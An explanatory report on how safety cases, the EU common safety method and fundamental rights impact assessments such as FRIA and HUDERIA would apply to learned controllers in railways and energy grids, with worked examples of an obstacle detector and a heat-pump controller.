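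Teams often rank hazards by scoring the likelihood and severity of each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A very rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a constant nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5. Ranking by score alone could therefore give a controller failure that poisons a town the same priority as harmless cloudiness in the water that customers complain about every week.

In many countries no regulator has to accept a water safety plan before the plant operates, and the plan has no equivalent of the gross disproportion test. Such a plan suits a controller like the one at Hwaseong in some ways, since frequent monitoring can catch a dose that drifts over several hours. But the utility mainly has to show that it monitors the water and knows what to do when a reading is wrong. It does not have to explain why the software will still choose safe doses in a flood unlike any the plant has had before.

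## Why did railways move away from operator safety cases?

Britain extended safety cases to railways nine months after the first offshore safety case rules took effect. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, while the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail. Train operators submitted their safety cases to Railtrack, the new company that owned the track and signals, and Railtrack submitted its own to HSE. Britain dropped these requirements in 2006. Suppliers of signalling equipment still have to write safety cases, and anyone who wanted to put a learned controller in charge of a mainline train would have to write one too.

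### Ladbroke Grove and the 2006 regulations

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. According to the trade union law firm Thompsons, it was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed this signal at red. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha, led the inquiry. He found that drivers had trouble seeing the signal, that this driver's training had been inadequate, and that Railtrack had not dealt with the earlier incidents.

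Both Railtrack and the train operator had accepted safety cases at the time. The eight earlier incidents were evidence against any claim that Railtrack had this risk under control, but having an accepted safety case did not make anyone act on that evidence. Cullen's second report, published in September 2001, covered safety management and regulation. Thompsons considers its chapter on the management and culture of safety the most important.

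Britain replaced railway safety cases with a system from a 2004 EU directive, which made mainline operators across Europe set up a safety management system and obtain a certificate for it. Under *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, nobody could run a mainline train without both after 30 September 2006. If Britain had kept safety cases as well, operators would have had to explain much the same arrangements twice. According to Infrasite's *New safety regulations for railways*, Bill Emery, chief executive of the rail regulator, ORR, welcomed the new rules for simplifying the law and reducing bureaucracy. The crash was not the main reason for the change. According to ORR, the part of the 2006 regulations that came from Cullen's inquiry concerned safety-critical work, including staff fatigue.

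A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling its risks. For example, it states who investigates when a driver passes a red signal, and how soon someone must re-examine the signal. The certificate shows that the safety authority has accepted these procedures. Certification is therefore based mainly on what a company does from week to week, which is where Railtrack failed. But Railtrack already had a procedure for re-examining signals like this one and did not follow it, so a certificate might not have helped.

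One drawback is that operators no longer have to argue in one document that their particular operations are safe. If a certified operator introduces a learned controller, the certificate shows that the operator has a procedure for judging changes, but it doesn't show whether the controller is safe.

### What still needs a safety case

The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for electronic signalling systems that affect safety. The supplier usually writes it, and has to define the system, show how it managed quality and safety during development, and explain why the system stays safe when components fail. The supplier also has to list the conditions under which the argument holds. For an obstacle detector, these might include a clean lens and a top speed of 80 km/h.

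The standard allows separate safety cases for a product, a type of use and a particular installation. A supplier could argue once that its camera and computer work, and somebody would then have to show that they suit a particular branch line. For a learned detector, much of the difficulty would be in the case for the branch line, because the detector's performance depends on how closely the line resembles its training images.

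Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, classify such a detector as on-board control and signalling equipment. EU rules require such equipment to go through a procedure called the common safety method. Tagiew and Balaji work at a research centre within Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but their paper is not an official position.

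### How a European railway approves a change

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the common safety method, which applies to technical, operational and organisational changes. Most of the work falls to the company that wants to make the change, such as a regional operator that wants to replace the drivers on a branch line with a learned obstacle detector.

The operator first decides whether the change is significant. If it has no effect on safety, the procedure ends there. Otherwise the operator applies six criteria, using expert judgement.

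| Criterion | The obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| Worst credible result of a failure | The train hits a lorry on a level crossing and derails |
| Novelty | New to the operator and to mainline railways |
| Complexity | Millions of learned parameters, connected to cameras and brakes |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Nobody on board sees a near miss |
| Difficulty of reversing the change | Hard once the drivers have found other jobs |
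| Earlier changes that seemed minor | None yet, but each retraining will count |

This change is clearly significant. The last criterion becomes important later, because an operator that retrains the model every month could call each new version minor. The regulation requires the operator to consider those versions together.

The operator then defines the system, including its purpose, functions, boundaries, surroundings and the assumptions behind the assessment. Next, a competent team looks for all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record. If a risk is so small that no further safety measure would be reasonable, the team records it and need not analyse it further.

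For every other hazard, the operator must use at least one of three methods to show that the risk is acceptable: applying an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The operator chooses the method, and the assessor may not impose one. The operator can use different methods for different hazards, so an ordinary standard might cover the brakes even if none covers the detector.

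An independent assessment body checks how the operator applied the procedure and whether the results are sound. The body needs accreditation or official recognition, but the operator normally appoints it, and it can even be a department of the same company if it is independent enough. The operator may disagree with parts of the assessor's report if it explains why in writing. The operator then signs a declaration that it has controlled all the identified hazards to an acceptable level.

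The national safety authority has less power than the offshore regulator, because it cannot ask for additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. That may be reasonable for a new type of axle, since the authority has decades of records. With a learned detector, an official may have good reason to doubt the model but no data to prove that it is dangerous, and the extra tests would be the obvious way to get that data.

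### Does any code of practice cover the detector?

A code of practice must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry, or the operator must justify it to the assessor's satisfaction. If an operator follows a suitable code, the risk counts as acceptable under the regulation without further analysis. This is the easiest route, and operators can use it for at least some of the hazards of most conventional equipment.

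No existing code does this for a learned detector. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) says that EN 50126, the main railway standard for managing safety over a system's life, does not yet address the development of machine learning models. Zeller and Schnitzer both work for Siemens, which would benefit from a standard it could follow. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), a report from the German standards institute DIN, also found no concrete standards or established processes for AI perception on railways.

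The closest candidate is the rail software standard EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, which Slovakia, for example, withdrew on 30 October 2026. An annex to EN 50716 discusses the challenges of AI only in abstract terms. In the standard's table of software design techniques, machine learning has a dash at the lowest integrity level, which means no recommendation for or against it.

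A draft amendment would change little and would not give operators a code that covers AI that replaces a driver's vision. CENELEC (2026) proposes to revise the clause on AI and machine learning, but EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, says the aim is to add guidance without new requirements and to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical. BSI, its British counterpart, describes the changes as broadly editorial. The draft went out for comment in April 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026) gives a publication date of April 2027.

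The regulation allows the operator to borrow a code from the car industry if the assessor agrees. The specification ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, describes how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles. But Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify the safety requirements an AI system must meet, so following it would not show that the detector works well enough.

Another option is to keep the learned model out of the safety argument. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, from the software company CLEARSY, describes a study for the International Union of Railways in which a model proposes that the track is clear and a conventional program checks the proposal against rules about gauge, curvature and whether the rails are parallel. Engineers can develop the checking program under existing standards, but its rules may miss some obstacles.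 A tree across the line hides the rails, so the proposal would probably fail the check, but a child crouching between the rails might leave both in full view, and the proposal could pass.

Regulators are also at an early stage. The Irish rail regulator, CRR, oversees AI in cableways under the EU's AI Act and is preparing for a possible wider role in rail, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission has presented a draft mandate for the EU's rail agency to review the common safety methods, according to the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. That review would be an obvious place to explain how the three routes apply to learned software.

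### Can a human driver be the reference system?

Under the second route, the operator compares the new system with a reference system that already has an acceptable safety record. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces, work under similar conditions, and still qualify for approval today. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can meet these requirements. The detector does not have to reproduce everything a driver does, because the regulation requires only similarity and the operator can compare one function at a time.

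The comparison also depends on the detector's interfaces, including its sensors. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a detector that uses one needs only a fairly simple comparison. If the sensors are not similar to the eye, the operator must use another reference system or another route to show that the detector is at least as safe. Approval could therefore be harder for a supplier that relies on laser or radar sensors, even if they improved detection in fog.

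The comparison also needs figures for human drivers, but few exist. To provide some, researchers tested 43 qualified drivers in two simulators and recorded 711 reactions. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The trains ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h.

These data show how fast drivers react to a cube they have noticed. Neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes the drivers missed, which is the most important figure for a safety comparison. The drivers also knew that cubes were coming, and on most routes met one every few minutes. A real driver may go for months without seeing anything on the track, so drivers probably performed better in the simulator than they would on a real railway.

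In accident records, drivers appear much less effective at avoiding collisions. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of two years of accidents in an unnamed European region, which found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions.

Braking distance explains much of this. In German field experiments, drivers typically spotted a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres at night. A train travelling at 160 km/h and decelerating at 1 m/s² needs about 990 metres to stop. If the driver sees someone at 240 metres and brakes instantly, the train will still be going about 139 km/h when it reaches them.

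Matching a human driver could therefore be quite easy at high speed. A defender of the comparison would say this is acceptable because railways keep people off the track mainly with fences and level crossing barriers, society accepts the remaining risk, and a detector that did no worse than a driver would leave that risk unchanged.

I think this defence has two problems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified, which weakens the argument. Railways test drivers' eyesight and knowledge but have never had to approve a driver's chance of spotting a fallen tree.

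The other problem is that an average miss rate can hide failures that happen together. Suppose drivers and a detector each miss one obstacle in a hundred. The drivers' misses will mostly be scattered, because one driver was tired and another was looking at the speedometer. The detector might miss every snow-covered tree on the same morning, on every train in the fleet. The regulation calls this a systematic failure, one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. To compare them fairly, the operator would need results for both drivers and the detector for each type of obstacle, light and weather, but there isn't enough published data for that.

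### What would an explicit estimate need?

If neither of the other routes covers a hazard, the operator must estimate the risk. The regulation sets design targets for failures of technical systems that could lead to an accident without anything else failing. If the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours. If it would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is at most one failure in ten million hours. Once the operator shows that the system meets the target and the related conditions, it does not have to reduce the risk further, whereas the British ALARP test can require further reductions.

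A fleet of 200 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take ten years to run ten million hours and 1,000 years to run a billion. Failure rates of one per ten million or one per billion hours are therefore far too low for an operator to demonstrate by test running alone.

For the detector, the operator also has to know how often obstacles appear. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours a train meets an obstacle it could stop for, and that each miss kills one person. To stay within one fatal failure in ten million hours, the detector can miss no more than one obstacle in 1,000. If a collision could derail a full train, the limit falls to one in 100,000. If obstacles are ten times as common as the operator assumed, both limits become ten times as strict. The regulation requires estimates to be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the requirements,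 so the operator would need good records of obstacles on its track.

This is a far higher standard than drivers seem to meet, although the figures are not directly comparable, because a driver can see a lorry and still be unable to stop. The regulation allows an operator to use a less demanding target for a specific hazard if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. That would again require measuring how well human drivers perform.

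Combining several detectors can achieve a low miss rate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes this for driverless freight trains, with redundant channels whose errors are statistically independent. If each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. But if just 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog, the combined rate is about eleven times as high. For two networks trained on the same images, the share of misses with a common cause may well be more than 1%.

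Even if the number is convincing, the regulation also requires the operator to control systematic faults through quality and safety processes defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". A learned detector's most worrying faults are systematic, and rail standards do not yet include methods for controlling them. The explicit route therefore depends on the same missing standard as the code-of-practice route.

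### What driverless trains have shown so far

Driverless metros avoid most of this problem because barriers keep obstacles off their tracks. Germany's safe.trAIn project, which ended in March 2025, addressed the harder case of a regional train on open track with no staff on board. According to DIN, the partners developed the system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. They also wrote an example safety case, limited to certain functions and AI-specific questions.

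The researchers began with a list of 22 ways AI can undermine safety, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. They split each concern into smaller goals for this train, set a requirement they could check, and chose a measurement or countermeasure to provide the evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to one component, a track detector that labels every pixel in a camera image as track or not track. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes how the institute's researchers led the assembly of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation.

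The hardest step is setting the thresholds. The researchers can measure how much a detector's accuracy drops in heavy rain, but they often don't know how large a drop would make the train unsafe. Zeller and Schnitzer say this takes expert judgement and recommend a team of railway, safety and AI specialists. An assessor would have to decide whether to trust that judgement without an accident record to check it against.

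Zeller and Schnitzer describe ways to deal with 17 of the 22 concerns, but say the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four others:

- **Synthetic data:** The team could not show that results from artificial images carry over to real ones.
- **Corner cases:** It lacked a reliable way to find the rare situations that matter and to recognise, during operation, scenes unlike the training data.
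- **Uncertainty:** The project did not address how to handle the model's uncertainty.
- **Data drift:** Methods exist for noticing that conditions on the line have changed, but the team had not applied them to this train.

They judged the last concern, a change in what counts as an obstacle, irrelevant because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is true of people, but new kinds of vehicle will appear on level crossings. For the detector to cope with them, it would need monitoring for data drift, which the project did not demonstrate.

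The four gaps are serious because they all concern whether the detector will work when the track looks different from the training data. Fraunhofer IKS is more positive, saying the project showed how to develop and validate trustworthy AI for safety-critical railway functions. The Siemens account is more persuasive because it identifies the missing parts of the argument. The inspection company TÜV NORD derived test criteria and assessed a version of the safety case limited mainly to the AI questions. That is useful practice for an assessor, but it is much less than approval of a train.

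The project also produced two German specifications. One defines basic terms for AI in railways, and the other sets out how to describe the conditions in which an AI system can operate safely. Both could become part of a future code of practice. An operator could already use the second to define its system under the common safety method, for instance by excluding operation in snow or above 80 km/h.

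A later German project, AutomatedTrain, ran a real train. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the project showed it was feasible to operate on an open network with no staff on board. But according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the driverless runs took place at a test centre, where a Siemens train drove itself between a siding and a platform at no more than 40 km/h and could brake for obstacles. On the Stuttgart commuter network, a second train carried a detector in shadow mode, monitoring the track without controlling the train.

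Starting at low speed makes the safety argument much easier. With the same braking as before, a train at 40 km/h stops in about 62 metres, so its detector has to detect obstacles only about as far away as a driver can see at night. An independent assessor, TÜV Süd, examined the project's work on the first five phases of the EN 50126 life cycle, which run from the initial concept to dividing the safety requirements among the parts of the system. Design and implementation, including training the detector, come in the sixth phase.

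## How does a rights assessment work?

The practice of studying a project's effects on people before it goes ahead comes from environmental law. A US statute that took effect in 1970 made federal agencies describe the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams and highways. Assessors later added social effects, such as how many families a reservoir would displace. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, a company should find out how its activities affect people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, and help put right any harm it causes.

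Since 2018, EU data protection law has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. In theory a DPIA covers every right, but Mantelero (2026) writes in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note of advice for researchers seeking EU funding, that in practice it mostly covers data protection. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that Mantelero also objects to assessors justifying their decisions in data protection terms, which hides how they weighed the other rights. A controller that reads only the total load on a power line processes no personal data, so it needs no DPIA even if its mistakes could leave people without heating.

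### The six parts of a FRIA

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act created a broader assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must carry one out before they use high-risk AI. The article exempts AI for critical infrastructure, but a utility could still do a FRIA voluntarily.

A hypothetical city-owned electricity company can turn down the heat pumps in 20,000 homes. When power is short on cold evenings, it wants a learned controller to choose which heat pumps to turn down and for how long, using smart-meter readings taken every 15 minutes. *Article 27* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists six things the company's assessment would have to contain.

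The company would first describe the process in which it will use the system, in line with the supplier's intended purpose. The description must state exactly what the software decides. Here, a dispatcher would decide whether there is a shortage, and the controller would pick the homes. If the supplier designed the controller for office buildings, the company should notice the mismatch at this point.

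The assessment then covers the period and frequency of use, perhaps "October to April, on up to 40 evenings, for no more than an hour at a time". One such hour in a winter is a nuisance, but 40 could worsen someone's lung disease.

The third element is a list of the categories of people likely to be affected. The company's records have one name per account, but the people in those homes include lodgers, babies and patients who have just left hospital. The list should also include the company's dispatchers.

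The company then describes the specific risks of harm to these groups, taking account of what the supplier has told it about the system. For example, if the supplier has documented that the controller estimates indoor temperatures poorly in badly insulated buildings, the company could write that a frail tenant's bedroom might fall below 14°C within an hour when it is -10°C outside. Describing the risk only as "loss of comfort" would be too vague.

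The fifth element is human oversight, which must follow the supplier's instructions. For this controller, an honest description might be that one dispatcher can cancel the whole operation but cannot check on individual homes.

Finally, the company sets out what it will do if harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain. Someone whose bedroom is freezing can't wait ten working days for a reply to a complaint form, so the company would need a telephone line that staff answer during every shortage and a way to restore a home's heating within minutes.

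None of the six elements requires the company to show that it needs the system, or that the remaining harm is small enough to accept. Most of the work in a safety case goes into that second argument. The article doesn't require an independent assessor or consultation with customers either. A non-binding recital encourages deployers to involve affected groups where appropriate. In *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"*, Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) ask for guidance on which groups are relevant and when consulting them is appropriate.

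### Notification and the draft template

After finishing a FRIA, a deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the AI Act) and send it a completed questionnaire. Unlike an offshore operator with a safety case, the deployer doesn't have to wait for a decision. The authority learns that the system exists and what the deployer thinks of it, but any challenge would probably come after the system has started to affect people.

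The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed, so a company would decide for itself whether retraining its controller had changed any of them. Rights assessments have no fixed review date, unlike safety cases, which have one every five years.

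The questionnaire is still a draft. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement the AI Act, wrote it with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the questions follow the structure of Article 27. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to test the draft on their own systems. The duty to carry out a FRIA applies from 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an automated online tool.

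Calvi and colleagues want questions that make deployers think critically, and say it must not be possible to automate the template fully. An online form that only stores answers and flags missing ones would meet this requirement. If the form also supplied ready-made text about risks to elderly customers, a deployer could finish the assessment without speaking to any elderly customers.

A deployer that already has a DPIA can refer to it in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. This saves work but may bring the narrow focus of DPIAs into the FRIA. dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page combined form, covers necessity and proportionality in its data protection part, where they concern data processing. The electricity company could show there that it needs meter readings every 15 minutes without showing that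 it needs to turn down anyone's heating.

### The four parts of HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has published a more detailed method, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). It is voluntary and can be used for any AI system, including one that controls infrastructure. It covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

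The first part is a context-based risk analysis. Assessors describe the system and look for risk factors in its setting, design and use. One such factor is "illusory" human oversight, where a person supervises in name but the system does most of the work. The assessors then list possible harms and decide how much further study the system needs. They also ask "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing technology would do the job better. For the electricity company, a cheaper night-time tariff might shift enough demand without any controller.

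The second part, stakeholder engagement, involves people the system may affect, especially those most at risk and those with little influence over its design. The assessors also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. If they all live in well-insulated houses, for example, they may not think of the frail tenant's bedroom. HUDERIA lets the project team decide whether and how to do this part. When the Council of Europe published the method in April 2026, it had not finished the detailed questions meant to support stakeholder engagement.

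In the third part, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could happen, then rates its probability and severity separately. Severity combines three ratings. Scale is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it, scope is how many people it reaches and for how long, and reversibility is how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility |
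|---|---|---|---|
| A heat pump fails to restart and a frail person dies of cold | Gravest | One or two people | None |
| Homes cool by one degree | Slight for most people | 20,000 homes, up to 40 evenings | Complete within hours |
| Leaked meter data show burglars when homes are empty | Serious for those burgled | Up to 20,000 homes, for months | Poor, since nobody can recall the data |

The second row is too simple, because HUDERIA tells assessors to consider who would suffer a harm more acutely. A one-degree drop may be slight for a healthy adult but much more serious for a newborn in an already cold room. The team would need separate ratings for such groups.

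The last part is a mitigation plan. The team's first preference is to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the person's situation, and finally to pay compensation. The electricity company could exclude homes with frail residents, limit each reduction to 30 minutes, send someone to check on a customer who reports a cold home, and pay for any damage. Unlike the British nuclear regulator's order of preference for safeguards, this one includes steps to take after the harm has happened. The team then reviews the assessment throughout the system's life.

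### Which rights can infrastructure control affect?

HUDERIA lists the rights most likely to be at stake in each sector. The Council of Europe describes the list as illustrative, and a utility would be unwise to use it alone. For energy management by private companies, the list gives only equality and non-discrimination. For public infrastructure, including energy management, it adds physical integrity, privacy, health and several others, although electricity is equally dangerous under private ownership. The entry for transport infrastructure also omits physical integrity, even though a signalling error can kill hundreds of people.

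These gaps may exist partly because people who study AI and rights have mostly studied decisions about individuals. FRA's *Assessing high risk AI fundamental rights risks* (2025) gives as examples decisions about who receives public benefits and who gets asylum. An AI that controls a water supply can make a whole town ill without ever making a decision about a named person.

The right to life is the most obvious right at stake. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments must take reasonable steps to protect people from deadly hazards they know about. In 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) that the authorities had violated the right to life because they had known of the danger and not done enough about it. A public water utility would be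 in a similar position if it kept a controller running after its own tests showed that the controller set dangerous doses during floods.

The UN General Assembly recognised a right to safe drinking water and sanitation in 2010. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has no separate article on water, so an assessor using the Charter would have to consider a contaminated water supply under other rights, such as the right to life or to physical integrity. Calvi and colleagues point out a similar problem with the environment, which the Charter protects as a principle without giving individuals a detailed right.

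A controller can violate the right to equal treatment without using any data on age or disability. Suppose a traffic-signal controller learns to shorten a pedestrian crossing's green phase because most people cross in eight seconds. The rule is the same for everyone, but someone with a walking frame may need 15. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination if the city cannot justify it. The city might find the problem by asking older residents, but not by looking at data on average traffic delay.

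Collecting meter and camera data can intrude on people's privacy. In 2018 a US appeals court held that the city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search under the US Constitution when it collected homes' electricity readings taken at 15-minute intervals, because the readings reveal what happens inside a home. The court found the search reasonable because the city used the data to run the grid, not to investigate crimes, but it added that more frequent readings might change its conclusion. Cameras at stations and treatment plants also raise questions about who watches the recordings and how long the operator keeps them.

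Control-room staff have rights too. HUDERIA mentions excessive surveillance, undue stress, unsafe conditions and loss of professional autonomy among the possible harms to a system's operators. Some of these harms also make the plant less safe. If the software records how fast each dispatcher approves its suggestions, and managers reward speed, dispatchers have a reason to approve suggestions without checking them.

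People also have a right to an effective remedy, but they cannot seek one unless they know that something happened. A customer whose heat pump slows down for an hour may think it is broken and call a plumber. The electricity company would therefore have to tell customers each time it used the controller, and keep records that people could use to prove a claim.

### The proportionality test

Most of these rights have limits. The EU Charter allows restrictions that have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and pass a four-step proportionality test. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, it must be suitable for achieving that aim, no less restrictive measure may achieve it equally well, and the burden on people must not be excessive compared with the benefit.

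Preventing a blackout is a legitimate aim for the electricity company. Turning down 20,000 heat pumps by 1.5 kilowatts each would save 30 megawatts, enough to cover a 25-megawatt shortage. But the pumps will work harder afterwards to warm the homes up again, so the company would have to show that it was not just postponing the shortage until nine o'clock.

The third step is harder to pass. Suppose refrigerated warehouses and paid volunteers can together give up 20 megawatts. The company then needs only five more megawatts, which it can get from about 3,300 homes. It cannot justify controlling all 20,000 homes by citing the severity of a blackout, because the less intrusive plan also prevents the blackout. At the last step, the company weighs the burden on those 3,300 households against the benefit. It might conclude that it can reduce their heating for half an hour, except in homes with newborn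 babies.

The test is easiest to apply to a public body, because courts developed it mainly to judge what governments do. Calvi and colleagues note that the Charter binds private companies only to a limited extent. A privately owned utility can work through the same four steps, but it may be less clear whether a customer could sue it for failing one.

No benefit to other people can justify violating an absolute right, such as the right not to be enslaved, tortured, or subjected to inhuman or degrading treatment. Infrastructure seldom comes close to this, but a controller that left a prison without water for days could help to create degrading conditions, and saving water for the city outside would be no defence. The right to life has a few narrow exceptions, all for the use of force, so they would not cover a death caused by making electricity cheaper. Governments do not have to remove every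 risk of death, however. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the duty to protect life must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, which leaves room for something like the ALARP test.

### Why harms and benefits don't simply add up

Suppose the controller saves each of the 20,000 households €20 a winter, or €400,000 in total, but creates a one-in-ten chance that one frail tenant will die. If a life is valued at €2.5 million, close to the official British figure, the expected loss is €250,000, so the plan would pass a simple cost-benefit test.

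A rights assessor could not accept this result, because the tenant would gain €20 and face nearly all the danger. Each of the other 19,999 households has a claim to €20, but none of those claims is nearly as strong as the tenant's claim not to die of cold. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrates the same idea with a man trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Most people think they should interrupt it, however large the audience.

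The number of people affected still matters. HUDERIA includes it as part of scope, and the last step of the proportionality test weighs the burden against a benefit that the whole public may share. If a dispatcher can save either one hospital or five similar ones, almost everyone would choose the five. But in a rights assessment, many small benefits do not by themselves justify a grave harm to one person, and a benefit to one person does not cancel a harm to another.

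In this example, the company can remove most of the danger by excluding the 500 homes with the frailest residents, which gives up €10,000 of the savings. An ALARP analysis would also require this, since €10,000 is far less than €250,000. But the analyst has to look at the frail tenants separately to find this option, and may never do so when starting from the average household.

### Should assessors give rights risks a score?

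HUDERIA does not specify how to combine its ratings, so a team may use calculations, a risk matrix or written rules. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether a rights assessment should use numbers at all.

There is a practical case for scoring. A company with ten risks and enough money for two safeguards will rank the risks somehow, and scores let outsiders see and challenge the ranking. A regulator can also use scores to compare companies or check whether a safeguard made a difference. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* describes the AI Act's underlying objective as a proportionate balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights. This offers some support for scoring, since a common scale makes balancing easier. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* goes further. It treats the protection of rights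 as a measure of risk and connects the Act's requirements to ALARP.

Standard ratings are also becoming easier to produce. In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

Opponents reply that people cannot measure violations of rights. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, contrast these violations with the physical harms that EU environmental and health rules cover, which scientists can quantify. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk belongs to product safety, not to a bill of rights. Calvi and colleagues object that combining probability with severity may not be enough when two rights conflict. For instance, more frequent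 meter readings might help the company find a dangerously cold home, but they also reveal more about everyone's private life. The company could not tell from two risk scores which right should give way, but a necessity and proportionality assessment would at least give it a way to decide.

Mantelero's note for researchers takes a middle position. Assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, but they don't turn the levels into numbers or average across rights. Averaging can hide the worst result. Suppose one system poses a very high risk to life and a low risk to three other rights, while another poses a medium risk to all four. With scores from 1 to 4, the first averages 1.75 and the second 2, so the system with the very high risk to life looks safer. The scores also only rank the risks, so a risk scored 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one scored 2.

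Rating harms in words rather than numbers only partly removes the difficulty. An assessor still has to decide whether a rare but irreversible harm is "high" or "very high", and two careful assessors may disagree. With numbers, they can at least see how far apart they are.

The objection that rights cannot be measured is weaker for infrastructure than for most uses of AI, because engineers can estimate how often a heat pump fails to restart, how many homes it would affect and how cold they would get. It is much harder to say how much it matters that the electricity company knows when somebody goes to bed. A sensible assessment would use numbers for what engineers can estimate, rate the seriousness for each right in words, and leave out an overall score. If the company could afford only one more safeguard, its managers would have to choose between protecting the meter data and checking on frail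 customers, and explain their choice.

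## What is the evidence that either instrument works?

The evidence for both instruments comes from official evaluations, accident statistics, inquiries and a few court cases. No government has tested either one in a randomized trial, and much of the evidence was gathered by people with a stake in the answer. There is far more evidence on safety cases than on rights assessments.

### What the offshore evaluations found

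HSE began evaluating Britain's offshore rules before all operators had finished their first safety cases. For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), staff selected 13 cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after each operator's planned improvements. The operators' estimates added up to four deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after it, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall.

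These are predictions by companies that needed HSE to accept the documents containing them, and nobody counted actual deaths. The concentration at three old platforms is believable, though, because old platforms had the most to fix.

HSE's correspondence with operators is better evidence, because it shows that inspectors read the safety cases and that platforms changed as a result. By the end of March 1995, inspectors had sent 13 notes about problems that an operator had to solve before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded by fitting new equipment, repeating their risk assessments and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

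Opinion surveys gave more mixed results. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so their confidence is weak evidence of the documents' quality.

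The industry spent roughly £1.2 to £1.4 billion on safety cases up to the end of 1995. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 to £4.6 billion over 15 years, with only £1.1 billion coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and most of the rest from fewer ordinary accidents. The financial justification for the rules therefore depended mainly on better everyday management, and in 1995 companies could quantify very little of that benefit.

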